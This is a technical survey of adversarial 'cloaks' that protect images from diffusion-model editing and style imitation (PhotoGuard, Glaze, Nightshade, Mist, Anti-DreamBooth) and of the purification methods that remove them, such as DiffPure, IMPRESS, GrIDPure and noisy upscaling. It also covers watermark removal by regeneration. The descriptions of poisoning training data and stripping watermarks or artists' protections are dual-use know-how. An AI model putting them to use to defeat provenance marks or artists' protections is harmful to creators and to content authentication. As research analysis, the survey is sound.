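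Accounting for the compression when computing the noise did not fully restore the protection. Still, a trainer with a mixed collection of pictures has to guess which remedy suits each one, and either remedy somewhat reduces accuracy on clean pictures.

### Limiting the bit rate

In 2024, researchers replaced these fixed remedies with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture to a short random code and the other rebuilds the picture from it. Training minimises

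squared error of the rebuilt picture + λ × bits in the code

and a larger λ forces the network to use fewer bits. The researchers found that autoencoders under such a limit tended to suppress the noise.

Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, suggests why. For independent bell-curve values, an ideal codec with allowed squared error D spends

½ log₂(σ²/D) bits

on a component with variance σ², and nothing at all if σ² is below D. Suppose that D is 100. A component of the picture that varies by about 50 levels has a variance of 2,500 and gets 2.3 bits. Noise that varies by 8 levels has a variance of 64 and gets none wherever the picture itself is flat. Where the noise lies on top of a strong component, the codec stores the sum with typical errors of 10 levels, which is more than the noise. As the bit rate falls, D rises, and the faintest components go first. The rule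 takes no account of whether a component is coarse or fine, so it should also reach the broad patterns that JPEG protects.

When the noise has one pattern per category, a code for ten categories needs only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits per picture, to record which pattern is present, so an autoencoder trained on the protected pictures could learn to keep it. The 2024 design therefore gives the network a learned code for each category. This code captures the noise that can be predicted from the category, so that the program can subtract it. A first pass removes most of the noise, and another produces the refined pictures. The method needs the category of every picture, which anyone training a classifier on them already has.

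## Style cloaks against image generators, 2023

The autoencoders that removed noise from unlearnable pictures had a tight limit on bits, and the noise was among the first information they discarded. Most of the image generators that worried artists in 2023 also passed pictures through an autoencoder, but theirs had spare capacity, which the cloaks released that year exploit.

### A compressor in front of the generator

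A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. In training, a program adds noise to clean pictures, and a neural network called the denoiser learns to estimate the added noise. Training on full-size pictures takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that training the most powerful models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single data-centre graphics processor. They also observed that most bits in a digital picture describe details people cannot see, so much of this computation is wasted.

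Their remedy, latent diffusion, separates the two jobs. An encoder E shrinks the picture x to a compact code z, the denoiser works only on codes, and a decoder turns the finished code back into a picture. Stable Diffusion, the best-known generator of this kind, reduces the 786,432 colour values of a 512×512 picture to 16,384 numbers. In training, the program mixes noise ε into the code,

z_t = √a_t × z + √(1 − a_t) × ε

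and adjusts the denoiser to minimise

average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

Here t is how far the noising has gone, a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, and ε_θ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise. Text-to-image models also give the denoiser a caption.

Rombach and colleagues call the first stage perceptual compression. They train the autoencoder with a perceptual loss, which compares a picture with its reconstruction using a neural network's features, and with a second network trained to distinguish reconstructed patches from real ones. They describe the code as perceptually equivalent to the picture, with imperceptible detail removed. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) describes an ideal in which the encoder gives semantically similar features identical codes and the decoder restores the details. This is close to the second step of the removal argument.

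Stable Diffusion's training does not produce such an encoder, which would stop any invisible cloak from reaching the denoiser. The loss measures only whether an ordinary picture looks right after encoding and decoding, and never compares the codes of two pictures that look alike. Stable Diffusion also does not round the numbers in its code, so small changes are not rounded away as they are in JPEG. Rombach and colleagues penalised the information in the code only slightly because they wanted faithful reconstructions, while the noise-removing autoencoders of 2024 used a much heavier penalty.

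The encoder is also a target that rarely changes. Liang and Wu (2023) point out in *Mist* that people who fine-tune a generator on someone's pictures usually leave the autoencoder unchanged, because altering it could disrupt the codes that the denoiser has learned to handle.

### Steering the encoder

PhotoGuard, a tool from MIT, protects photographs against editing. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, describe two versions. The simpler one moves the photograph's code towards that of another picture, such as a plain grey one:

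minimise over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², with no value of δ above 16/255

In one example, a user asks Stable Diffusion to turn a photograph of two men watching tennis into a wedding photo. When the photograph is protected, the generator still follows the text and draws two men in wedding suits, but the picture has visible faults. A version that needs more computation chooses δ to make the final edited picture grey. It works backwards through only a few of the denoising steps, because all of them together need more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor has. With this version, the wedding suits disappear as well.

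Salman and colleagues made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared each with the same edit of the unprotected picture, using the same random starting noise. On SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures, the edits scored 0.58 with the encoder version of the protection and 0.50 with the version that needs more computation. Edits of pictures with random noise of the same strength scored 0.75, and Salman and colleagues judged them almost identical to the unprotected edits.

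The effect depends more on the perturbation's pattern than on its size. Random changes mostly cancel out inside the encoder, while changes whose signs match the encoder's sensitivities add up, as they do in other models.

Contrary to the removal argument, a learned perceptual compressor can pass on a faint change and amplify it until the output is visibly wrong. The argument still holds for an ideal codec, but training a codec with a perceptual loss does not make it ideal. Someone removing a cloak can also run the picture through a stricter codec before it reaches the encoder.

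Salman and colleagues warned that cropping, filtering or rotating a picture might defeat their perturbations, and that no perturbation would transfer perfectly to future models. They proposed that developers train each new model to respond to the old perturbations as it would to a planted backdoor, so that protected photographs stay protected. Without such cooperation, the warning about future models has proved right. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), no existing method for protecting pictures against editing works against closed commercial editors.

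### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze also works through the encoder, but it aims for a restyled copy of the artist's own picture instead of a grey one:

minimise over δ: ‖Φ(Ω(x,T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α × max(LPIPS − p, 0)

Φ is a generator's feature extractor (the encoder in Stable Diffusion), Ω(x,T) is the copy of x in the target style T, and p is the perturbation budget, an LPIPS score of 0.05. The program ranks candidate styles by their distance from the artist's own and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Shan and colleagues advise artists to keep the same target for all their work, so that every picture shifts the imitator's model toward the same style.

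The Glaze paper describes training models to imitate four working artists and 195 historical painters, then asking other artists whether the protection had succeeded. For the four working artists, 94.3% judged it successful with Glaze, compared with 4.6% without it, the rate at which imitation fails by itself. Across all the imitated artists, raising the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.2 added only about three percentage points, so most of the effect came at a strength that most artists accept. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures, 87.2% still judged the protection successful. The figure stayed above 90% when Glaze and the imitator used different encoders.

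*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, is meant to damage a generator for all its users. The protector picks a concept such as "dog" and an unrelated one such as "cat". A generator produces typical pictures of cats, and the program perturbs real photographs of dogs, within an LPIPS budget of 0.07, until their features match those of the cats. The captions still say "dog", so a company that trains on enough of these pictures ends up with a generator that draws cats when users ask for dogs.

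Poisoning a concept takes relatively few pictures, because even a huge training set has few examples of most things. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of concepts appear in fewer than 240,000 pictures. The poisoned pictures also all change the model in the same way, whereas ordinary pictures of a concept vary a great deal and change it in different ways.

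In tests on Stable Diffusion XL, the group added poisoned pictures to a training update of 100,000 new ones. About 100 were enough to make the generator draw the wrong thing, while the same attack with Glaze's perturbations took about 800. Damage to one concept spread to related ones, so poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon". After attacks on 250 concepts, the generator could no longer produce meaningful pictures.

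A real company's update may be much larger than 100,000 pictures. In a model trained from scratch on a million pictures, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, at about 2% of them. If that rate held for a concept with 240,000 clean pictures, protectors would need about 4,800 poisoned ones, which many artists could supply together but few could supply alone.

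### Disturbing the denoiser

AdvDM, an earlier method from Liang, Wu and others, has no target picture. It raises the denoiser's error on the cloaked picture:

maximise over δ: average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z′_t, t)‖² over random ε and t

where z′_t is the noised code of x + δ. The aim is to push the picture out of the range that the model can represent, and the generated pictures come out chaotic.

Mist combines a denoiser objective with an encoder objective like PhotoGuard's, under a budget of 17/255. The encoder objective's target is a dense, high-contrast pattern made of the word "MIST". Liang and Wu combined the two objectives because imitators use different methods. Textual inversion teaches the generator a new word for a style and leaves the denoiser unchanged, so a perturbation computed on the denoiser works well. DreamBooth retrains the denoiser on a few pictures but usually keeps the encoder,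 so a perturbation aimed at the encoder should survive the retraining better.

The tests used paintings by Van Gogh and measured precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals. Under DreamBooth, precision was 0.88 without protection, 0.38 with the denoiser objective, 0.26 with the encoder objective and 0.10 with both. Under textual inversion, precision was 0.22 with both, weaker protection than either objective alone (0.02 and 0.04). Liang and Wu suggest that the two objectives may interfere with each other.

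*Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) protects portraits from an imitator who trains a denoiser on the cloaked photographs. Because that training changes the denoiser, the program retrains its surrogate model while it adjusts δ. In each round, it trains a copy of the surrogate on clean photographs, adjusts δ to raise the copy's error, and then trains the surrogate itself on the newly cloaked photographs.

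One study cloaked four photographs of each of 50 people, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. It then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set and generated new pictures of the person. Cloaking raised the share of generated pictures in which a detector found no face from 7% to 63% in one collection of photographs, and from 10% to 31% in another. Forty people looked at six generated pictures of each person from the first collection. On average, they rated 4.72 of the six as good quality without the cloak and 0.42 with it.

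The budget had a large effect. In the table, likeness is a face recogniser's similarity score between the generated faces and the real person.

| Largest change to a colour value | LPIPS of the cloaked photograph | No face found | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7% | 0.63 |
| 0.01 (about 2.6/255) | 0.01 | 8% | 0.58 |
| 0.03 (about 7.7/255) | 0.12 | 44% | 0.38 |
| 0.05 (about 12.8/255) | 0.21 | 63% | 0.33 |
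| 0.10 (about 25.5/255) | 0.40 | 76% | 0.21 |

At the smallest budget, the cloak worsened the generated pictures' automatic quality score but hardly protected the face. The default budget gave an LPIPS score of 0.21, close to the 0.2 at which Shan and colleagues called Glaze's changes clearly visible. The comparison is rough because LPIPS comes in several versions, but it weakens these cloaks as counterexamples to the removal argument. The generator does amplify them, but some are strong enough for a careful viewer to see, and a faithful codec should preserve the visible part.

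### What the perturbations look like

Liang and Wu describe the perturbation from Mist's encoder objective as resembling a watermark embedded in the background. In *DIA*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on 700 pictures with the same pixel budget of 0.05. PhotoGuard left an even, scale-like pattern, AdvDM left broad, slowly varying patterns, and Glaze's traces were hard to see. The Glaze tool that artists use limits LPIPS rather than the change to each pixel, so the comparison did not quite test Glaze as they use it.

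The more conspicuous perturbations also disrupted editing more. Hong and colleagues measured how much the editor altered parts of the picture it should have left alone. The average LPIPS change was 0.09 for unprotected pictures, 0.19 with Glaze, 0.26 with PhotoGuard and 0.28 with AdvDM. Glaze's low score is unsurprising because it was built to stop style imitation, not editing.

JPEG keeps broad changes better than fine ones, as the calculation for a single block showed, so a broad pattern like AdvDM's should lose less to compression than fine-grained noise of the same strength. However, broad patterns are easy to see in smooth areas.

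Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, split clean pictures and pictures altered by Glaze or Nightshade into wave patterns of different fineness and direction, and compared the strength of each pattern. In a rendering of a hand, Glaze's changes were concentrated in the same directions as the picture's own shading. Other pictures gave similar results, and none of the perturbations looked like random noise, which would be spread evenly over all patterns.

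Martin and colleagues' evidence on broad patterns is inconsistent. Maps of the differences show both tools weakening the broadest patterns, while curves averaged over all directions show both tools strengthening them. They also blacked out one part of the clean picture at a time and measured the average difference from the cloaked one. This test reveals little about the cloak, which is so faint that the result depends almost entirely on how bright the blacked-out part was. They acknowledge that lighting dominates the test on smooth objects.

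A perturbation that follows a picture's structure is harder to see, because of masking, and harder to filter out without harming the picture. But it is also partly predictable from the picture, and Martin and colleagues link this regularity to the success of networks trained to remove cloaks.

### The makers' own tests

Van Le and colleagues blurred or compressed their cloaked photographs before training the generator on them.

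| Processing of the cloaked photographs | No face found | Likeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 0.33 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 48% | 0.42 |
| Blur, 5 pixels wide | 19% | 0.51 |
| Blur, 9 pixels wide | 7% | 0.59 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 19% | 0.49 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 11% | 0.56 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 8% | 0.59 |
| Unprotected photographs, no processing | 7% | 0.63 |

They concluded that processing "slightly weakens" the defence, because the generated pictures still scored badly for quality. The face measures suggest a much larger loss. JPEG at quality 70, an ordinary setting, removed about four-fifths of the cloak's effect on face detection and half its effect on likeness. The quality scores are hard to interpret because the experiment did not include uncloaked photographs processed the same way. A generator trained on blurred or heavily compressed photographs may produce poor pictures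 even if the photographs were never cloaked.

Liang and Wu cut 64 pixels from each side of their cloaked paintings and enlarged the rest to the original size, which recalculates every pixel and softens fine detail. Under DreamBooth, precision with the combined objective rose from 0.10 to 0.72, most of the way to the 0.88 for unprotected paintings. With the denoiser objective alone it rose to 0.96, so no protection was left. The combined objective kept more of its effect under textual inversion, where precision was 0.44, against 1.00 for unprotected paintings. Liang and Wu nevertheless described Mist as the only method still effective after this treatment, based on sample pictures comparing it with Glaze and random noise.

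Shan and colleagues tested more countermeasures against Glaze. Some of their imitators added noise to the cloaked art or compressed it before training a generator on it. They then tried to repair the generator's pictures with a denoiser or an upscaler, a program that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. At least 85.3% of artists still judged the protection successful. However, the imitators did not repair the cloaked art before training, so the test does not show whether the protection would survive that.

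In another test, the imitator retrained the encoder on cloaked art, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done with face recognisers. This reduced the cloak's influence on the style but made the generated pictures much worse, and the cloak's success rate stayed above 88.7%. After Glaze's release, outsiders tried smoothing cloaked pictures repeatedly with a filter that preserves edges. Shan and colleagues trained a generator on such smoothed pictures and reported that Glaze still worked.

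From the start, the Glaze team said on its website and in messages to artists that the tool was not a permanent solution and that future attacks could defeat it. It warned that a later countermeasure might expose art already cloaked and published, and said it hoped Glaze would give some protection while laws and regulation caught up. By June 2023 artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times, and the team had not yet seen an attack succeed.

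## Removal by diffusion models, 2022 to 2024

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to remove faint perturbations and was built to protect classifiers from adversarial examples. The method had been public for ten months when Glaze came out in March 2023. Over the next two years, researchers used the same idea to remove watermarks and then cloaks.

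### Noise, then denoising

DiffPure first mixes random noise into the perturbed picture x′:

x_t = √a × x′ + √(1 − a) × noise

A smaller *a* means more noise, as in the training of a diffusion model. The noise hides fine detail first, including the perturbation, while large shapes stay recognisable because they extend over many pixels. A model trained on ordinary pictures then removes the noise step by step and fills in the lost detail from what it has learned. It needs neither the original nor any examples of perturbed pictures, unlike LightShed, a later remover described in Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

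Nie and colleagues proved that the overall statistics of clean and perturbed pictures never move further apart as noise increases, so more noise hides the perturbation better. But more noise also erases what the picture shows. The best amount was therefore fairly small, and it increased with the strength of the perturbation.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, a classifier protected by DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy against attackers who knew about the purifier, compared with 65.2% for the best comparable classifier trained on perturbed images. Accuracy under attack fell to 39.9% when the model removed the noise without fresh randomness at each step. DiffPure was also slow, and it could not repair changes of colour.

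Those accuracy figures did not hold up. An attacker optimising through DiffPure has to compute gradients back through many denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory and makes the gradients vanish or explode. *DiffAttack* (2023) dealt with these problems and defeated diffusion-based purifiers, much as Athalye and colleagues had defeated earlier purifiers. This kind of attack matters less to somebody removing a cloak, because they pick the purifier after the protector has published the image.

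### How much noise a guarantee needs

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, gave the method a formal basis. They considered a detector trying to tell whether a picture carries an invisible mark after someone has added noise and regenerated it. The detector may know everything, including the secret key. Its advantage is the share of marked pictures it flags minus the share of clean pictures it flags by mistake. Their theorem implies that, when the noise goes straight onto the pixels,

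advantage ≤ 2Φ(‖δ‖ / 2σ) − 1

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation (the square root of its total squared change), σ is the typical size of the noise on each colour value, and Φ(u) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below u. The formula does not include the denoiser, and the limit holds for every denoiser and every detector because no later processing can bring back a mark that noise has hidden.

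The guarantee is very general, but it takes an enormous amount of noise. A colour picture of 512×512 pixels has 786,432 values. If a cloak changes each of them by 8/255, its length is

‖δ‖ = √786,432 × 8/255 ≈ 27.8

on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. To hold the advantage to 10%, ‖δ‖/2σ must be about 0.126, so σ must be about 110. That is noise 110 times as large as the whole range from black to white. It would destroy the picture. A picture whose values typically lie 0.25 from their average has a length of about 222 when measured from plain grey. Under such noise, even a detector that knew exactly which picture to look for would have an advantage of only 68% in telling it from a grey rectangle.

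Noise with σ = 0.2, or about 50 levels out of 255, already makes a picture very grainy. But for the same cloak, ‖δ‖/2σ is still about 70, so the upper limit on the advantage is indistinguishable from 100%. To keep the advantage to 10% at this noise level, ‖δ‖ could be no larger than it would be if a single colour value changed by 13 levels.

The theorem allows for a detector that knows the sign of every change and adds the changes up, as a watermark's owner does to find a mark under heavy noise. Its pixel-space bound therefore cannot explain why removers succeed with mild noise.

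The denoiser is a likelier explanation. It reconstructs what ordinary pictures would most plausibly contain, which does not include patterns computed to mislead a particular encoder. It has no access to the key and does not search for the cloak. The noised picture still holds enough information to reveal the cloak, but the denoiser discards that information. The formula gives only an upper limit on how much information survives, and the actual amount can be far lower. How much lower depends on the denoiser and the cloak, and only experiments can show it.

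### Noise inside the encoder

In their main attack, Zhao and colleagues do not add noise to the pixels. They pass the picture through an encoder such as Stable Diffusion's, add noise to the compact code, denoise the code and decode it. The bound becomes

advantage ≤ 2Φ(L‖δ‖ / 2σ) − 1

where L is the factor by which the encoder stretches or shrinks this particular mark. A good encoder lets natural pictures through and shrinks artificial additions, so less noise should do.

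Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an encoder that projects a picture onto a smaller space of natural pictures. If the mark looks like random noise, its squared length shrinks in proportion to the number of values that remain. Stable Diffusion's code has 48 times fewer values than the picture, so such a projection would cut the length by a factor of √48, or about 7, from 27.8 to 4. Holding the advantage to 10% would then require noise of about 16, but the strongest noise in the experiments was below 1. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the gap is so wide that this version of the bound does not explain the results either.

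Against cloaks, removers that add noise in latent space may work less well than those that add it to the pixels. Zhao and colleagues note that L can be far above 1 when a mark is designed as an adversarial perturbation on the encoder, and that such a mark would resist removers that use the encoder. PhotoGuard and Glaze are designed this way. They also point out that this design does not affect removers without a neural encoder, such as those that add noise directly to the pixels.

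A second theorem concerns the quality of the result. If a denoiser nearly always restores a noised clean picture, it will usually restore the noised marked one too, with a somewhat higher chance of failure. When the noise is as large as the mark's length in the code, a failure rate of one in a million rises to at most about 0.27%. This upper limit grows exponentially as the noise weakens, so with much weaker noise the theorem is again uninformative.

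Removal worked much better in the experiments than the theory suggested. Zhao and colleagues marked 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures with each of four watermarking schemes, then tried to remove the marks by regenerating the images with Stable Diffusion and two neural image compressors. All three tools removed over 99% of the marks from three of the schemes, which typically changed a colour value by only two or three levels. The fourth scheme, StegaStamp, changed values by about ten levels and noticeably blurred the pictures. Only Stable Diffusion removed its marks, and only when it added substantial noise, which lowered the picture quality.

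This is close to what the removal argument predicts. Two of the regenerators were codecs, and they erased the marks that were hardest to see, while the mark that survived best was somewhat more visible. The codecs' output was somewhat blurred, so they were not ideal codecs. Regeneration became the standard attack on watermarks. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), the winning entry used regeneration in a watermark-removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

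### Invisibility as a clue

Two removers aimed at cloaks go further and directly exploit the cloaks' invisibility to people. A remover does not have the original picture, but the cloaked version is designed to look almost the same, so it is a good guide to what the cleaned picture should look like.

Cao, Li and colleagues, in *IMPRESS*, combined this with a second observation. When Stable Diffusion encodes and decodes an ordinary painting, the painting comes back nearly unchanged. A Monet protected by Glaze comes back visibly different, because the encoder has misread it. The cloak reveals itself by doing its job. Their program starts from the cloaked picture x′ and looks for a cleaned picture y that solves

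minimise ‖y − D(E(y))‖² + α × max(LPIPS(y, x′) − p, 0)

where E and D are the encoder and decoder. The first term asks that the picture survive encoding and decoding. The second applies a penalty only when y starts to look different from the cloaked picture, by more than the allowance p.

To test it, Cao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on 24 works by one painter at a time and used two automatic classifiers to identify the style of the pictures the model generated. The table gives the share of pictures for which a classifier ranked the painter's style in its top three out of 39.

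| Training pictures | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Protected by Glaze | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Glaze, then heavy JPEG compression | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Glaze, then added noise | 47.9% | 40.9% |
| Glaze, then shrinking and enlarging | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| Glaze, then IMPRESS | 87.0% | 82.3% |

Added noise alone did almost nothing, which fits the account above: a faint pattern survives noise unless something then discards it.

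A protector who expects IMPRESS can add its first term to the cloak's calculation, so that the cloaked picture also survives encoding and decoding. Cao and colleagues tried this with the term at many strengths. At the best strength, Glaze protected as well as before, but IMPRESS still brought the first classifier's accuracy back to 81.9%. At the highest strength, the cloak hardly worked, and accuracy was 77.1% without any cleaning. Cao and colleagues suspect that the two goals conflict, because a code far from the picture's real content cannot also decode back to the picture.

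The IMPRESS test was limited because Cao and colleagues had to rebuild Glaze from its description and used painters from WikiArt, whose styles a generator may already have learned. The Glaze team objected to the automatic scores and to the method's weak results on contemporary artists. IMPRESS also looks for a fault in the encoding, so it might be less effective against a cloak that mainly targets the denoiser.

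An, Yan and colleagues (2024) introduced INSIGHT in *Rethinking the Invisible Protection against Unauthorized Image Usage in Stable Diffusion*. As Pleimling and colleagues describe it, the person removing the protection photographs the protected picture to approximate what a human viewer sees. INSIGHT then uses a diffusion model's encoder and denoiser to adjust the protected picture towards the photograph. Its main target was Mist.

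The camera acts here as a crude perceptual codec. It keeps the visible scene, but its lens, sensor and slight misalignment disturb patterns that depend on exact pixel values. INSIGHT uses the photograph only as a reference, whereas Herley's film pirate, recording from a cinema seat, had to sell the recording itself with its faults.

### Compression against editing

Protection against editing was easier to remove. Within two months of PhotoGuard's publication, Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) reported in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* that ordinary compression could defeat such protection.

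In Cao and colleagues' tests, heavy compression with JPEG, a standard from the early 1990s, did about as well as IMPRESS, the remover they had built. They protected 80 portraits with PhotoGuard's stronger version, asked Stable Diffusion to change the backgrounds, and compared each result with the same edit of the unprotected photograph. On SSIM, where 1 means identical, the edits of protected photographs scored 0.41. JPEG compression raised this to 0.52 and IMPRESS raised it to 0.49, though IMPRESS was marginally ahead on two other scores.

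None of the scores came near 1, but that does not prove that much protection was left. Compression itself changes the photograph that the editor starts from, and the experiment did not include compressed copies of unprotected photographs. Cao and colleagues also relied on sample pictures, and judged the cleaned edits free of obvious faults.

### Many light passes

DiffPure works less well for removing protective perturbations from art than for defending classifiers. A classifier only needs to recognise the subject, but an imitator wants to copy the brushwork, and adding a lot of noise in one step replaces much of it with detail generated by the model. The diffusion models that researchers commonly used for purification also worked on smaller images than Stable Diffusion needs.

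*Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, by Zhao, Duan and colleagues, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2024, introduced GrIDPure, which changes the procedure in three ways. It cuts a large picture into overlapping tiles, so that the purifier can work at full resolution, and averages the overlaps to hide the seams. It adds noise in many small rounds instead of one large one. After each round, it blends a little of the previous version back in. Each round adds too little noise to destroy the picture's structure, but the repeated rounds gradually remove the protective perturbation.

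GrIDPure's purified versions of paintings cloaked with AdvDM closely matched the originals, though less closely than the cloaked versions did. A typical colour value differed from the original by about 3.4 levels in the cloaked paintings, about 7.5 after GrIDPure and about 20 after DiffPure. LPIPS gave the same order, at 0.04, 0.07 and 0.44. By both measures, GrIDPure changed the paintings more than AdvDM had, yet it still destroyed the protection. This is because the protection depended on the direction of the change, and the purifier's errors do not line up with the encoder's weaknesses.

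The supplement to *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* reports the effect on portraits, using the same two face measures as the Anti-DreamBooth tests.

| Training photographs | AdvDM: no face | AdvDM: likeness | Anti-DreamBooth: no face | Anti-DreamBooth: likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 4% | 0.59 | 4% | 0.59 |
| Cloaked | 100% | 0.00 | 96% | 0.03 |
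| Cloaked, then DiffPure | 6% | 0.55 | 4% | 0.56 |
| Cloaked, then GrIDPure | 4% | 0.56 | 0% | 0.56 |

The strong protection in the second row depended on how the imitator trained the generator. Those figures are for a light form of training that also adjusts the text encoder, the part that turns a caption into numbers. When the imitator left the text encoder unchanged, the share of pictures without a face fell from 100% to 26% for AdvDM and from 96% to 18% for Anti-DreamBooth, compared with 7% for unprotected photographs. An imitator could therefore avoid most of the protection without meaning to.

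Ordinary image processing also removed much of the protection. On an automatic quality score where lower is better, a generator trained on cloaked portraits scored 425, against 120 for unprotected ones. After moderate JPEG compression of the cloaked portraits, the score was 130, and after blurring it was 119. Zhao, Duan and colleagues then recomputed the cloaks to work on average over a range of transformations, but the scores rose only to 137 and 126. This is less encouraging for protectors than Shin and Song's results on classifiers. The range included blur and colour changes, though apparently not JPEG compression, so the 137 is not a result for a cloak designed to survive compression.

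Researchers also tried to make a cloak that would survive DiffPure by including the purifier in the optimisation. Before cleaning, this cloak was weaker than the ordinary one, scoring 282 rather than 425. After cleaning it scored 133, close to the score of an unprotected picture. A similar attempt against the repeated passes of GrIDPure also failed. These failures are weak evidence that no cloak could survive purification. Optimising through the purifier at every step ruined the cloak even without cleaning, so it was done at only some steps, and full optimisation against GrIDPure needed too much memory to attempt. Earlier defences based on random cleaning looked equally strong until someone found a better optimiser.

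GrIDPure takes about two minutes to process a picture on a data-centre graphics card, while Glaze takes about ten minutes to cloak one. GrIDPure works better on photographs and modern styles than on oil paintings, because it tends to remove the texture of the paint along with the cloak.

### What judges saw

Automatic scores are a poor guide to whether a generator has learned to imitate an artist's style, so Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr used human judges in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze (version 1.1.1, at its highest strength), as well as Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

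They chose ten artists with varied styles. Five were historical, including Dürer, Munch and Hopper, and five were contemporary artists from the portfolio site ArtStation whose styles Stable Diffusion could not already imitate. For each artist, they trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures, with or without cleaning them first, and generated pictures for ten prompts, such as "a shoe" and "a village in a thunderstorm".

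Hönig and colleagues tested four ways of getting round the protection. One added a little noise to the pictures. Another was DiffPure, run with a more recent diffusion model than the one Mist's makers had used in their test. A third, IMPRESS++, extended Cao and colleagues' method and also steered the generator away from faults it had learned from cloaked pictures. Of the four, only IMPRESS++ needed access to the generator's internals.

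The fourth method, noisy upscaling, changed one step in a test from the Glaze paper, in which Shan and colleagues had combined JPEG compression with a diffusion-based upscaler. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the marks left by JPEG. Because the upscaler had been trained on pictures with random noise, they replaced the compression with noise. The upscaler then removed both the noise and the cloak. Neither step worked alone, since added noise leaves the cloak in place and the upscaler largely preserves it.

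Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each pair of pictures, both made from the same prompt. One picture came from a generator trained on an artist's protected art, and the other from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected art. The judges chose which picture had higher quality and, separately, which better matched samples of the artist's style. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture from the generator trained on protected art. A rate of 50% means the judges had no overall preference, so the protection made no difference. A rate near 0% would mean that the protection almost always made the imitation worse.

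The table averages the ten artists and the two questions.

| Treatment of the protected pictures | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 26.5% | 14.2% |
| Added noise | 25.9% | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| IMPRESS++ | 30.4% | 31.6% | 34.5% |
| DiffPure | 28.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Noisy upscaling | 44.5% | 40.5% | 43.5% |

Noisy upscaling had a median success rate across artists of above 40% against all three tools. It worked about equally well on contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%), which answers the objection the Glaze team had raised to IMPRESS.

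Hönig and colleagues also counted the best of the four methods for each prompt, which raised the rates to between 54% and 58%. These rates overstate the imitator's success because they compare four attempts with a single picture from unprotected art. The judges' votes also decided which attempt was best, so luck alone would raise the rates. But a real imitator can also make several attempts and keep the one that looks right.

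Glaze did badly even when nobody tried to remove it. The original evaluation implied that imitation would succeed at most 10% of the time on this measure, but the new study found a rate above 25%. The difference probably comes from the training program. The Glaze team's program imitated even unprotected art poorly, and it used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper named version 2.1. Hönig and colleagues used a popular public program that was not designed to get around cloaks.

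The use of lay judges is open to question. Shan and colleagues had asked artists, but most artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to join a study that might expose the tools' weaknesses. A few confirmed that the methods had worked on their own styles. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary viewers matter because they might buy an imitation. However, careless judges vote at random, which pushes the rate towards 50% and makes removal look more successful than it was. Answers in a pilot study were barely better than chance, so the researchers added checks to filter out poor ones. The low figures in the table's first row show that the remaining judges could see large differences, but they may still have missed subtle losses of style that an artist would notice.

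Results also varied widely between artists, which the averages don't show. One contemporary artist kept fairly good protection. After noisy upscaling of the artist's Glaze pictures, the imitations won only 12% of the votes on quality and 30% on style. For another artist, they won more than half of the votes on both questions. Imitation from protected art tended to fail for artists whose work was imitated poorly even from unprotected art. Artists cannot check in advance which group they belong to.

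### Glaze 2.1 and the team's reply

Hönig and colleagues told the tools' makers about their results before publishing. Glaze 2.0 came out after their user study ended, so they tested it separately. Its changes were more visible, but noisy upscaling still removed them and allowed almost perfect imitation. An updated Mist protected the art no better. This goes beyond the original argument about codecs, because a generative model can also remove visible marks that don't look like part of the picture. Both follow-up tests used sample pictures from one contemporary artist with a cartoon style, and no judges rated the results.

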